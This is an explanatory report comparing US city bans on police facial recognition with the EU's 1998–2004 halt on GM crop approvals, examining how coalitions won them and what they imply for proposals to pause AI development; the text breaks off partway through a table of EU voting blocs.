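# What local and regional technology moratoria achieved, and what that implies for AI pauses

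## What a technology moratorium is, and the two cases in outline

A technology moratorium halts some activity involving a technology, and the people who impose it present it as temporary. Scientists have declared moratoria on their own experiments, governments on nuclear tests and police drones, and companies on products they could have sold. Two cases, one local and one regional, have unusually long records. Since 2019, about twenty US cities have barred their police from using facial recognition, software that compares a photographed face with a collection of known ones. From 1998 to 2004, the European Union (EU) approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops. In both cases, much of the rest of the world carried on with the technology. A country or group of companies that paused the development of artificial intelligence (AI) on its own would be in a similar position, so both cases are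 relevant to the debate over an AI pause.

### Moratorium, ban, licence and de facto halt

The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where an emperor's edict could postpone the day debtors had to pay. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016), a study of twelve past cases, defines a modern moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. The activity may later be permanently prohibited, resume as before, or resume under new controls. The drafters of a moratorium have to decide which activities it covers, who adopts it, whom it binds, and whether it ends on a set date, after an outside event, by a vote, or through some combination of these.

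Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no stated end. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since a city council can repeal a ban whenever it has the votes, and people in the debate use the words loosely. In a 2019 ABA Journal article, *As facial recognition software becomes more ubiquitous*, Catherine Crump, who directs a law and technology clinic at Berkeley, described the first city laws as moratoria. Frank Noto, president of the community group Stop Crime SF, objected to San Francisco's law because it was not a moratorium. Noto argued that a permanent rule would prevent later uses such as identifying a kidnap victim.

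Moratoria come in two designs, which Spivack and Garvie, in *A Taxonomy of Legislative Approaches to Face Recognition in the United States*, call time-bound and directive. A time-bound moratorium, like the one that Springfield, Massachusetts passed in 2020, runs for a set period. A directive moratorium, which a Massachusetts state bill proposed, runs until the legislature acts, for instance by authorising the technology in a statute. If legislators do nothing, a time-bound moratorium expires, but a directive one stays in force and after enough years is hard to tell from a ban.

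A licence rule allows an activity only with permission, given case by case. The council of Urbana, Illinois adopted one in August 2026, under which police will need the council's approval for new technology and databases, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*. European law has also had a licence rule for GM crops since 1990, which requires companies to get approval before they sell or sow one.

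Officials can create a de facto moratorium without changing the licensing rules if they stop deciding applications. In 1999 Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters that the EU was about to have one, "though legally-speaking we cannot call it that", according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999). The EU later denied before a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel that any moratorium had existed. The panel found that there had been one, and that it was both general, because it covered every pending application, and de facto, because nobody had formally adopted it, according to the case summary in InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006).

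Nobody declared the halt, so sources disagree about its dates. The timeline in the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *U.S. vs. EU* (2005) shows approvals stopping in October 1998. The WTO panel's finding covers only June 1999 to August 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary from the US trade representative's office, and August 2003 is just the month the WTO set up the panel. When approvals resumed in May 2004, DW's *Europe Lifts GM Food Ban Despite Public Opposition* (2004) put the length of the halt at five years and LabMedica's *Europe Allows Sale of Genetically Modified Corn* (2004) put it at six. October 1998 is the better start date for measuring effects because applicants could not get approvals after that, regardless of what ministers said later.

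### What moratoria are for

Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering (deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate) and found that most did not say what the halt would achieve or how. They address this by sorting past moratoria by purpose.

The most familiar purpose of a moratorium is to buy time to study a risk and write rules for it. Biologists did this in the 1970s, when they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. During the pause they ranked experiments by expected danger and adapted existing laboratory containment methods. Research resumed under enforceable guidelines, which authorities later relaxed without mishap. A voluntary pause on experiments with dangerous flu viruses went less well. Herzog and Parson read it as an attempt by researchers to calm the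 public while keeping control in their own hands. After several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government imposed a broader funding pause in October 2014. This kind of moratorium is hard to design because it has to cover the dangerous activity while still allowing the research that would show how dangerous the activity is.

Other moratoria express a norm. Opponents who think an activity is wrong in itself will not change their minds because of a risk assessment. They would prefer a ban but lack the votes for one, so they accept a moratorium as a partial victory and use it to rally supporters. Herzog and Parson call these principled-conflict moratoria and expect pure examples to be rare, because opponents on principle usually need allies who care about risk. A moratorium can also become a norm just by lasting. When Herzog and Parson wrote, every nuclear-armed state except North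 Korea was still observing a moratorium on weapons tests, though no treaty in force required it.

Bargaining moratoria also exist. They suspend acts that each party to a negotiation is tempted to commit but that would wreck the talks, such as a weapons test during test-ban negotiations. Herzog and Parson class the EU's halt on GM crops as a mixture of bargaining and risk management. They do not think it settled the argument over risk. Opponents distrusted the experts, many had objections beyond safety, and the EU never acknowledged the halt as a deliberate suspension to learn about the risks. They suggest it may still have helped by exhausting both sides until they were willing to give up absolutist positions.

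Another argument for halting a technology early is that it becomes entrenched once enough agencies, firms and careers depend on it, and then nobody can stop it. Herzog and Parson take this worry seriously for climate engineering but reject its strongest forms, partly because governments would make the main decisions and a private market in global climate control will probably never exist. That reason does not apply to face-matching software or GM seed, which private companies sell. Spivack and Garvie report that by 2016 a quarter of the nearly 18,000 police agencies in the United States already had access to a face recognition system, so a city that acted in 2019 was early only compared with other cities.

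### How the two technologies work

A police facial recognition search usually begins with a picture of an unknown person, such as a frame from a security camera. An officer may edit the picture first, for example to change the angle of the face, and this can affect accuracy. The software then builds a "faceprint" from features such as the position of the eyes and the distance between the cheekbones, and compares it with the faceprints in a database of mugshots or driving-licence photos. It returns a set of possible matches with a statistical likelihood for each, as ABA Journal explains, but does not establish who the person is. In 2015, officers in Jacksonville, Florida searched with a phone photo of a man who had sold them $50 worth of crack cocaine. The system returned five candidates, including Willie Allen Lynch, who received an eight-year sentence and maintains his innocence. His lawyer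 learned of the search eight days before the trial, and the court refused to order disclosure of the other candidates. Live facial recognition uses the same matching to check every face that passes a running camera against a watch list.

A GM crop is a plant altered by genetic engineering, usually to resist insects or survive a weedkiller. For example, the company Syngenta gave its Bt11 maize a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which makes the plant produce a protein toxic to the European corn borer, a caterpillar that feeds on maize. GM grain looks like any other grain, and the US trading system routinely mixes the two. Regulators approve each variety separately for each use, so a company may have permission to import a variety as animal feed but not to grow it. In 2004 GM varieties accounted for about 85% of the soybeans and 45% of the maize planted in the United States,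 according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology.

### The two cases by date

US police have searched face databases since at least 2001. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition, by a vote of 8 to 1. Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland in California followed within months. By July 2020 Spivack and Garvie listed ten municipalities with bans, including Boston, all in California or Massachusetts. Portland in Oregon, Minneapolis and others joined later in 2020 and in 2021. From 2022 some places loosened their bans, including New Orleans and Virginia. The United States still has no national rule in 2026. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that five members of Congress reintroduced a bill on 25 September that would stop federal agencies from acquiring the technology and tie federal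 grants to matching bans by the states. Local councils are still taking up the question for the first time. *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill* (Maui Now, 2026) reports that early that month a committee in Maui County, Hawaii, put off a facial recognition bill while advancing another on licence plate readers.

In the European case, the EU already had a working approval system for GM organisms. It authorised 18 between 1994 and 1998, according to the Canadian government's *Chronology* of the dispute, but stopped after October 1998. In June 1999 five governments declared that they would suspend new authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The United States took the matter to the WTO in May 2003. The new rules took effect in April 2004, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 May 2004* (2004)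 then authorised the sale of sweet corn from Bt11 maize. The approval covered imported corn but not cultivation in Europe.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) lets each member state ban the growing of a GM crop that the EU has approved. Seventeen countries, and four regions in two others, opted out in 2015, according to World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation*. At the time, only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, was approved for cultivation in the EU.

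### What a halt can stop

A technology passes through several stages between the laboratory and the street or field, and a moratorium can interrupt any of them.

| Stage | What stops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Experiments that produce new knowledge | Some recombinant DNA work in the 1970s |
| Development | Turning knowledge into a working product | Most proposals for an AI pause |
| Sale | Putting a new product on the market | GM crops in the EU, 1998 to 2004 |
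| Purchase | Acquiring the product | City facial recognition bans; the 2026 federal bill |
| Use | Operating the product, or growing the crop | City facial recognition bans; national GM opt-outs since 2015 |

The city bans applied at the last stage. They stopped local governments from acquiring and using a product, but companies could still improve it and sell it to the police in the next county. The EU's halt came a stage earlier and had a wider effect. A single approval covered the whole EU market, so withholding it kept a new variety from farmers, importers and shops, although varieties approved earlier stayed legal at EU level. The national opt-outs are narrower than the EU's halt. They cover growing but not imports, and under the directive's preamble they should not prevent research.

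Most proposals to pause AI would pause development, typically the training of systems above some level of capability or computing power. Neither of the two cases directly stopped development. Any effect on developers came through customers they lost or expected to lose.

### Four tests of a moratorium

To assess what a moratorium achieved, we need to ask whether the activity fell, whether it moved somewhere else, whether anyone used the time, and whether the halt outlasted the coalition that first won it. Answering any of these questions requires some estimate of what would have happened without the moratorium.

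Comparing activity before and after a moratorium can overstate or miss its effect, so similar places without a ban are a better guide. US soybean exports to the EU fell from 9.8 million tons in 1995 to 3.6 million in 2004, but the EU had approved a GM soybean before its moratorium began and kept importing it. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology attributes the decline mainly to cheaper competitors such as Brazil. Maui's police do not yet use facial recognition, so a ban there would produce no visible drop, even if it kept them from adopting the technology the following year.

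Movement is hard to establish because a spreading technology will grow outside the restricted area anyway. American farmers would have planted a lot of GM soy without the European halt, so only the extra planting that the halt caused counts as movement. Police searches can move more directly. Police forces across Florida can use Pinellas County's face database, so a department without its own system can still get a search. Where a city has a ban, a search that its officers get from another force counts as movement if they would otherwise have run it themselves, but the other force's own searches do not count.

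Rules passed during a moratorium may have been coming anyway. The EU rewrote its GM legislation in 2001 and 2003, during the halt, yet Herzog and Parson note that the need for a revision was clear by the late 1990s. The fair comparison is with the later or weaker rules that governments might have passed without the pressure of a blocked approval system. Virginia's two-year moratorium on government drones, which began in 2013, is easier to judge because its supporters said at the outset that lawmakers would use the two years to write regulations with the police and other interested groups.

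The survival of a moratorium can also be misleading. A moratorium may last because its supporters designed it well, or because hardly anyone wants the product back. More than a year after the new European labelling rules took effect, few if any foods in the shops carried a GM label. Manufacturers had reportedly changed their recipes to avoid one because they feared customers' reaction. Those customers might have kept GM food off the shelves even without a moratorium.

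## The coalitions and events that produced the moratoria

Campaigns against police facial recognition and against GM crops had both been under way for years before events gave them enough support to win. A draft law was the most useful thing the US campaigners had prepared.

### A law that cities could copy

In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which litigates and lobbies on civil rights, proposed a model law that requires police departments to get the city council's approval, after a public hearing, before they acquire a surveillance tool. Federal anti-terrorism grants had been paying for police surveillance equipment, so departments could usually acquire it without public debate, according to ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)*. Many councils that adopted a version of the law also asked for a yearly report and a written policy on how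 officers may use each tool. The campaign began in 11 cities with the support of 17 national organisations, according to ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation*. The ACLU's Chad Marlow counted more than 17 million residents covered by these laws by the time Dayton and Detroit passed the 20th and 21st.

The model law gave councils a veto but did not ban anything. San Francisco added a ban to its version in May 2019. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, dates the city's change of policy to a 2014 incident in which an automated licence-plate reader mistook Denise Green's Lexus for a stolen car. Six officers stopped Green and forced her to her knees at gunpoint, and the city later paid $500,000 to settle the resulting lawsuits. The case showed that a machine's mistake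 could lead to an armed stop, although it did not involve facial recognition.

San Francisco also had a supervisor, Aaron Peskin, who was willing to sponsor the law. ACLU lawyer Matt Cagle helped draft it, and a coalition of 25 civil rights and privacy groups supported it. Local opposition was minimal. None of this was unique to San Francisco, and six other public bodies in Northern California already had surveillance rules. The most likely reason San Francisco came first is that it was still writing its general surveillance law in 2019, when facial recognition had become controversial, so its drafters could include a ban from the start.

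Oakland only needed to amend an existing general law to ban facial recognition. Brian Hofer, who chaired the city's privacy commission, copied and pasted San Francisco's wording, according to The Daily Beast's *Facial Recognition Bans* (2019). The ban took up five sentences of a 12-page law. Fewer than ten people spoke about it at the council meeting, and none opposed it. The police had wanted to remain able to search recorded footage with the software. The council refused, but the department said it did not use the software. Councillors in Ithaca, New York, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, then asked Oakland for the text.

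Local governments copied these laws most easily around San Francisco Bay. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021) counted at least 25 local governments with laws on police surveillance technology by January 2021. Thirteen had banned facial recognition and 15 had general oversight rules, so only a few had both. Most of the Massachusetts bans were stand-alone laws. A city could pass a ban without adopting the ACLU's full oversight system, but the campaign for that system had given other cities lawyers, local groups and contacts to draw on.

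### The accuracy tests and the 2020 protests

In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, reported tests of commercial facial recognition systems. Most falsely identified African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The New York Times reported the result on 19 December 2019 (cited in DeGroff and Cahn). San Francisco, Somerville, Oakland, Berkeley, Brookline and Alameda had already passed their bans by then, so the federal tests cannot explain the first wave of bans.

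They gave later campaigns better evidence, though campaigners did not always use it. The ACLU of Minnesota gave residents a telephone script for telling their council member that facial recognition had an error rate of up to 34.7% for dark-skinned women, compared with less than 1% for light-skinned men. Those figures come from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, not the face-matching software that police use and NIST tested. Neither study turned the public against the technology, and Vice reported that about half of Americans still trusted the police to use it.

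On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and people protested in all 50 states. The protests brought facial recognition into the debate about policing, though it had no part in Floyd's death. Police in many places were using it to monitor protesters, according to New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills* (2020). Reporters also learned that Detroit police had wrongly arrested two Black men, Robert Williams and Michael Oliver, after false matches. In June IBM said it would stop offering the technology, and Microsoft and Amazon soon said they would not sell it to local police. Campaigners now faced fewer well-funded opponents, since technology companies had recently lobbied hard against bans.

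The best evidence that support widened is that bans spread beyond California and Massachusetts, where all the earlier ones had passed. From August 2020, Vice's timeline adds bans in Jackson, Mississippi; Portland, Maine; Portland, Oregon; Vermont; New Orleans; Minneapolis; and Virginia. The protests do not explain all of these. The New Orleans ban passed after activists found out that the police were using facial recognition, despite having told them otherwise. Virginia's bill gained support after journalists revealed that officers had been using Clearview AI, a face-search service, sometimes without their superiors' knowledge. Results were weaker in Pittsburgh, where the rule had large loopholes, and in Madison, Wisconsin, which exempted much police use.

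### Minneapolis and Austin

In Minneapolis, the coalition existed before George Floyd's murder. Restore the Fourth Minnesota, a volunteer group named after the constitutional amendment against unreasonable searches, restarted in 2019 and joined the ACLU and others in an anti-surveillance coalition in 2020. Chris, one of the group's organisers, described the campaign in an interview with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The coalition approached Steve Fletcher, a council member who had already worked on surveillance, and the city adopted non-binding privacy principles. The coalition next wanted a full oversight law based on the ACLU's model.

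When Floyd's murder put the council under pressure to act, the coalition switched from seeking a full oversight law, which needed the agreement of many different parties, to seeking a halt to facial recognition. Chris called this a "more narrow but achievable aim". The protests also brought in new activists. Munira Mohamed of the ACLU of Minnesota told Vice that nobody could know how the original proposal would have fared without them, but that typical middle-aged white residents would have been harder to persuade.

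The council passed the ban unanimously in February 2021, almost nine months after the murder. Police opposition was late and weak. The department and the state police association declined to comment for Axios' *Minneapolis bans police from using facial recognition tech* (2021). Police chief Medaria Arradondo complained after the vote that the council had not consulted him, according to Inverse's *Minneapolis is the newest major city to ban facial recognition tech*. Minnesota Daily's *Minneapolis City Council unanimously votes yes on facial recognition technology ban* reports that the ordinance lets departments ask the council for exceptions.

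Austin's city council acted within 17 days of George Floyd's murder. Austin police had shot dead Michael Ramos, an unarmed man, a month before the murder, and during the protests officers seriously injured several demonstrators with beanbag rounds. Council members heard eight hours of testimony, most of it demanding changes to the police. By 9 June the mayor and all ten other members had co-sponsored four resolutions, according to Community Impact's *Initial public safety reforms gain unanimous Austin City Council support* (2020). One of them, written by Greg Casar, barred facial recognition, chokeholds and the use of tear gas on protesters. "I hope that we don't miss this moment," said Delia Garza, the mayor pro tem, in The Texas Tribune's *Austin City Council unanimously limits police officers' use of force* (2020). The council passed the resolutions unanimously on 11 June.

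The police objected more openly in Austin than in Minneapolis, but the published accounts record no argument about facial recognition. Chief Brian Manley argued that officers sometimes needed tear gas and military equipment, but could not give an example when a council member asked for one, according to an account from the University of Texas at Austin (2020). The head of the police union also spoke against the resolutions. The facial recognition ban passed as one item in a package on the use of force, and even people who followed the subject could miss it. Vice names Jackson and Portland, Maine as the first cities outside California and Massachusetts to pass a ban, although Austin had passed one two months earlier.

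The trigger event seems to have helped in different ways in the two cities. Austin's council could pass a ban almost at once because it was ready to pass nearly anything that restrained the police. In Minneapolis, organisers used the same public anger to finish a campaign they had already begun, but they gave up their larger aim to do so.

### Why campaigns went to cities

Mohamed said the police lobby is powerful, especially in state legislatures, so opponents of facial recognition have to work city by city. Mohamed saw this as a real loss, because a city ban leaves other police agencies free to use the technology and share results.

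Massachusetts fits that account. Six of its municipalities had passed bans of some kind, and in December 2020 the legislature passed a bill that would have stopped public agencies from using facial recognition. The governor had it cut back. Under the revised version, police could ask the state's motor vehicle registry to run a search if they had a warrant or swore there was an emergency. DeGroff and Cahn do not say how much of this was due to police lobbying. In 2020, 19 state legislatures considered limits on police use of biometrics such as facial recognition, and by the following April only Vermont and Virginia had passed bans.

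Virginia doesn't fit the lobbying explanation well. Delegate Lashrecse Aird's bill originally required only that local governments approve any police use of the technology. Senators wanted an outright ban, and the stronger bill passed with support from both parties. But Aird had spent several years getting colleagues to pay attention. A city campaign could be much quicker because it needed only one sponsor and a majority on a small council, and it could copy text from existing measures. Campaigners also tried at the state level, where the ACLU was advising legislators in at least five states in 2019, but they succeeded mostly in cities.

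### Mad cow disease, soybeans and a sheep

European opponents of GM crops also had an early success. According to Skogstad (2011), in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, Green parties and environmental groups persuaded the EU's institutions in the 1980s to treat GM organisms as new and risky, which led to the 1990 licensing law. A proposal in the European Parliament for a five-year ban on selling some products of genetic engineering failed by one vote. The wider public became involved only in the second half of the 1990s, after three events in less than a year.

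The first was the crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease of cattle. Regulators had relied on scientists who advised that people could not catch it from beef. In March 1996 the British government admitted they were wrong. A month later the European Commission, on the advice of another scientific committee, approved a GM soybean over the objections of member states. Although BSE has nothing to do with genetic engineering, the crisis gave people a reason to doubt officials who said a food was safe, and consumer and environmental groups made that argument very effectively.

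In late 1996, the annual shipment of American soybeans to Europe included GM beans for the first time. Monsanto had developed them to survive its weedkiller Roundup. Europeans would now be eating them, often without a label, although the shipment had revealed nothing new about their safety. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell 2000) found that the public strongly opposed GM food but was roughly neutral about GM crops. People cared most about food safety and having a choice, and less about the environmental dangers that some activist groups emphasised.

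In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal. The cloning had no bearing on whether GM maize was safe to eat. Within a day, press coverage had moved from the scientific achievement to Hitler, and within three days to eugenics and designer babies. Bauer and Gaskell, in *Researching the public sphere of biotechnology*, think that at another time the public might quickly have forgotten both Dolly and the soybeans. They attribute the lasting effect to a debate that had been building slowly since the early 1970s.

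### What the opinion surveys measured

Opposition to GM food rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 53% in Britain, according to the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey. These figures are often used to show how fast opinion turned, but with Britain's 1999 figure wrongly given as 51%. *Biotechnology and the European public* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2000) reported the 1999 results, and a later Eurobarometer report gives the level of support for GM food in each country for both years.

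These percentages cover only the people Gaskell classed as supporters or opponents, about half the sample. Interviewers asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Gaskell counted people as opponents only if they thought it useless, risky, morally unacceptable and not worth encouraging. Supporters thought it useful, acceptable and worth encouraging, whether or not they saw a risk. The calculation left out everyone who gave another combination of answers or skipped a question.

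| Measure | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents in France, among those counted | 46% | 65% |
| Opponents in Greece, among those counted | 51% | 81% |
| Opponents in Britain, among those counted | 33% | 53% |
| Opponents in the EU, among those counted | 39% | 53% |
| Opponents in the EU, among everyone surveyed | 20% | 24% |
| Supporters in the EU, among everyone surveyed | 32% | 21% |

Among everyone surveyed, the share of consistent opponents rose by only four points, while the share of supporters fell by eleven. Most of the change came from people who stopped supporting GM food without becoming opponents on all four questions. The loss of supporters may have influenced politicians deciding whether to approve GM food as much as a rise in opposition would have.

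The surveys also cannot show how much of the collapse in support was due to soybeans, Dolly, the campaigns or the governments' own actions. The first survey took place in October and November 1996, after the BSE announcement, so its figures already include any immediate effect of BSE. The second took place in November 1999, more than a year after the EU had stopped approving GM crops, and could have picked up the effects of the halt and the publicity around it. Optimism about biotechnology in general had also been falling since 1991.

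### The European coalition and the supermarkets

Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth led the campaign, with consumer organisations, religious groups and, later, associations of small farmers. Their protests were mostly small. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's offices, and others blocked ships or destroyed trial fields, but there seem to have been no marches of tens of thousands. But the movement had allies in power. Greens sat in several national governments, including Germany's, where the Green politician Jürgen Trittin was environment minister. The European Parliament used the BSE crisis to force the Commission to give its consumer department responsibility for food safety, including GM food.

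The biotechnology industry was poorly organised in the 1980s, but by the mid-1990s it was lobbying effectively for faster approvals. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. By then, Austria, Italy, Luxembourg and France had responded to public opposition by banning GM products that the EU had approved. EU voting rules also allowed a minority of governments to hold up new approvals.

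Supermarkets then began dropping GM ingredients. Iceland, a small British chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, did so in March 1998, and the larger chains and food manufacturers followed in the spring of 1999. Gaskell attributes the later withdrawals mainly to competition, since no chain wanted to be the one still selling GM food. But people in British focus groups said that the withdrawals confirmed what they had suspected, and that they had been eating unsafe food without being told. Most of the withdrawals came after EU approvals had stopped in October 1998, so they did not start the halt. By the time five governments declared it openly in June 1999, however, the withdrawals had shown ministers that shops would not object.

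### Whether protectionism mattered

Moral campaigners sometimes share a cause with businesses that stand to profit from it. Economists call this a coalition of "baptists and bootleggers", because both preachers and illegal distillers gained from laws against selling alcohol. Some explanations of the European halt describe such a coalition, in which environmentalists supplied the argument while European farmers and biotechnology companies wanted protection from American competitors.

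Protectionism by biotechnology companies does not explain the opposition to GM crops. Europe's biotechnology industry was on the losing side, having opposed special rules for GM organisms in the 1980s, and its association, Europabio, later wanted EU rules brought closer to those of world trade. The case for protectionism by farmers is stronger. Small farmers' groups objected to what they saw as an American industrial model of agriculture, at a time when the United States was also challenging Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef. Skogstad cites research by Kurzer and Cooper which found that opposition was strongest where organic farmers had allied with environmental and consumer groups. Organic farmers may dislike GM crops on principle and also gain customers from the crops' bad reputation, and the evidence does not separate the two motives. But farmers' groups joined a campaign that environmentalists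 had begun, so protectionism probably broadened the coalition rather than creating it.

### What the two campaigns had in common

| | City facial recognition bans | EU halt on GM crops |
|---|---|---|
| Who bore the direct cost | Local police | Seed companies and exporters, many of them American |
| What the public gave up | A possible help in solving crimes | Products with little visible benefit to shoppers |
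| Main opponents | Police chiefs and unions; technology companies until 2020 | Biotechnology companies; the US government; parts of the Commission |
| Allies in office | Individual council members | Green ministers; members of the European Parliament |

In both cases, campaigners had organised before the trigger event and had sympathisers in office who could act on it. The most important events also discredited the people in charge of the technology more than the technology itself. Floyd's murder made it harder to trust the police with a new tool, and BSE made it harder to trust food regulators. Dolly the sheep was the exception, because she changed how people imagined biotechnology. Both campaigns could also win in a single city council or national government without first winning everywhere.

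Most people gave up little that they valued under the moratoria, though this was truer of GM food than of facial recognition. Gaskell calls GM food's lack of usefulness to consumers its "Achilles heel". The same people who rejected it accepted risks from genetically engineered medicines. Defenders of facial recognition could point to a benefit, and New York's police commissioner credited it with 998 arrests in 2018. Police could use this argument again after a ban, and within months of the New Orleans ban, the ban's supporters feared an attempt to reverse it.

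Each campaign also had advantages that the other lacked. American campaigners had a text to copy, test results broken down by race, and the names of people the police had wrongly arrested. European campaigners could not point to anyone harmed by an approved GM crop, but they had a foreign company to oppose and supermarkets to pressure. If enough shoppers refuse to buy GM food, shops will change what they sell, but people cannot opt out of having their faces in a police database, so the American campaign had to win through legislation.

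## How a minority of governments stopped GM crop approvals in Europe

In June 1999, five of the EU's fifteen governments declared that they would block new GM crop approvals. They held enough votes to stop the others from approving a crop. But under EU law, if ministers could not decide within three months, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had to decide for them. The halt lasted until 2004 because the Commission did not do so for more than five years.

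### The approval procedure of the 1990s

The rules came from the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990). A company that wanted to sell a GM crop faced up to six steps:

1. The company applied to the national authority of the country where it planned to sell the crop first. The authority had 90 days either to reject the application or to send it to the Commission with a favourable opinion. Days spent waiting for more information from the company did not count.
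2. The Commission passed the file to the other countries, which had 60 days to object and had to give reasons. If none of them objected, the first country approved the crop for the whole EU.
3. If a country objected and the national authorities could not settle the matter, the Commission drafted a decision and put it to a committee of government representatives, whose votes carried different weights.
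4. If a qualified majority of the committee supported the draft, the Commission adopted it. Otherwise the Commission had to send a proposal "without delay" to the Council, where ministers from each government vote.
5. The Council had three months to act, again by qualified majority.
6. If the Council had not acted by then, the Commission had to adopt its own proposal. The country that had received the application then issued the formal consent.

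The last step required formal consent, which gave one government another chance to stall. In March 2000 the EU's highest court found that France had no right in 1998 to suspend the approval of three GM maize varieties already cleared at EU level, according to the Canadian government's *Chronology*.

### Thirty votes out of 87

Larger countries had more votes in the Council, though not in proportion to their populations. Hansard's *Nice Council* (2000), a record of the British parliament, lists 10 votes each for Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, and 2 for Luxembourg. The total was 87. A proposal needed 62 votes to pass, so 26 were enough to block it, according to CVCE, a research centre on European integration.

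The five governments that declared a suspension were Denmark (3 votes), France (10), Greece (5), Italy (10) and Luxembourg (2). Together they had 30 votes, four more than they needed to block approvals. The group could have lost either Denmark or Luxembourg, but not both, and it would not have had enough votes without France, Italy or Greece.

The five governments made their declaration at the end of a 20-hour meeting of environment ministers. Castle's *EU agrees on tougher GM food control* (1999) reported that France had asked for a formal moratorium and that the ministers refused after Britain objected that it would be illegal. A diplomat explained that governments clearly could not say "we are not going to apply the law". The five governments instead announced how they would vote. Their statement, which eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) reproduces in English,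 said they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing.

Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden signed a separate declaration at the same meeting. They said they would take "a thoroughly precautionary approach" and would not authorise any GM product until someone had demonstrated that it had no adverse effect on health or the environment, but they did not promise a suspension. Read literally, their condition was harder to meet than the one set by France and its allies, because the EU could pass a labelling law but no experiment can prove that a crop has no adverse effects at all. These seven governments had 39 of the 87 votes, which brought the total for the two declarations to 69. Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal had signed neither.

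### Why the Commission did not use its power

The 30 votes could prevent a majority in the committee and then in the Council, but formally they could not stop an approval, because the directive then obliged the Commission to act. In June 1999 a Commission spokesman told Castle that no approvals were likely soon because "it has not been possible to reach a qualified majority". That had been true for a year, and it explains why ministers had approved nothing, but it does not explain why the Commission had also approved nothing.

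The Commission could avoid its duty to decide because the directive set no deadline for it to put a draft decision to the committee, which it chaired. National authorities had 90 days, objecting countries had 60 days and the Council had three months, but the Council's three months began only when the Commission referred a proposal to it. In March 2003 Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner, told ministers that the committee would not meet to consider applications until October at the earliest. The WTO panel later attributed the halt to acts and omissions by the five governments, the Commission, or both.

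Thirteen of the applications already had a favourable opinion from the EU's scientific committee on plants in 1998, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, so they were not waiting for scientific advice. The Commission also opposed a general suspension, at least officially. CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* (1999) reports that Wallström's predecessor, Ritt Bjerregaard, asked governments to explain their positions in full and to list any changes they wanted to the labelling rules.

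The Commission was probably cautious partly because an earlier approval had led to national bans. In December 1996 it approved an insect-resistant maize from Novartis despite considerable opposition from Austria, Britain, Denmark and Sweden. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy then banned the maize on their own territory, according to *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU* (Tiberghien and Papic, 2006).

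These countries used the directive's safeguard clause, which let a government provisionally restrict an approved product if it had "justifiable reasons" to think the product was a risk to health or the environment. The EU then had three months to uphold or overturn the ban through the same committee procedure. In April 1997 EU scientific committees found the Austrian and Luxembourg bans unjustified. The Council refused to decide, and in September the Commission demanded that all three countries drop their bans, but they did not. The Commission could also act by default here, but that would have meant ordering an elected government to let farmers plant a crop that most voters distrusted.

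After this, a Commission approval no longer guaranteed that a company could sell its crop everywhere in the EU. More approvals would probably have led to more national bans, undermining the single market that the approval system was supposed to protect. By June 1999, approving a crop would also have meant overriding a large group of governments rather than a few. The Commission's legal duty had not changed, and in 2002 its spokeswoman Pia Ahrenkilde said the moratorium had no legal basis and called it "a political problem".

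### How the conditions for ending the halt changed

The five governments had set a condition that the EU could meet, but this took years, and governments added more conditions along the way. In July 2000 the environment ministers supported continuing the halt until the Commission had proposed rules on labelling and tracing. The Commission published its proposals a year later and assured the United States that approvals would soon restart. But in October 2001 eight governments said the rules had to be in operation first. In January 2003, a month after ministers agreed on the text of those rules, nine governments demanded that the EU approve no GM seed for planting until it also had rules on "coexistence", meaning keeping GM crops separate from other crops.

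The governments behind each demand are listed in *Chronology* and eu.dk. Adding up their votes shows that the group willing to hold up approvals became larger:

| Date | What had to happen first | Governments | Votes out of 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | Adoption of labelling and tracing rules | Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg | 30 |
| October 2001 | Labelling and tracing rules in operation | Austria, Denmark, Finland, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden | 41 |
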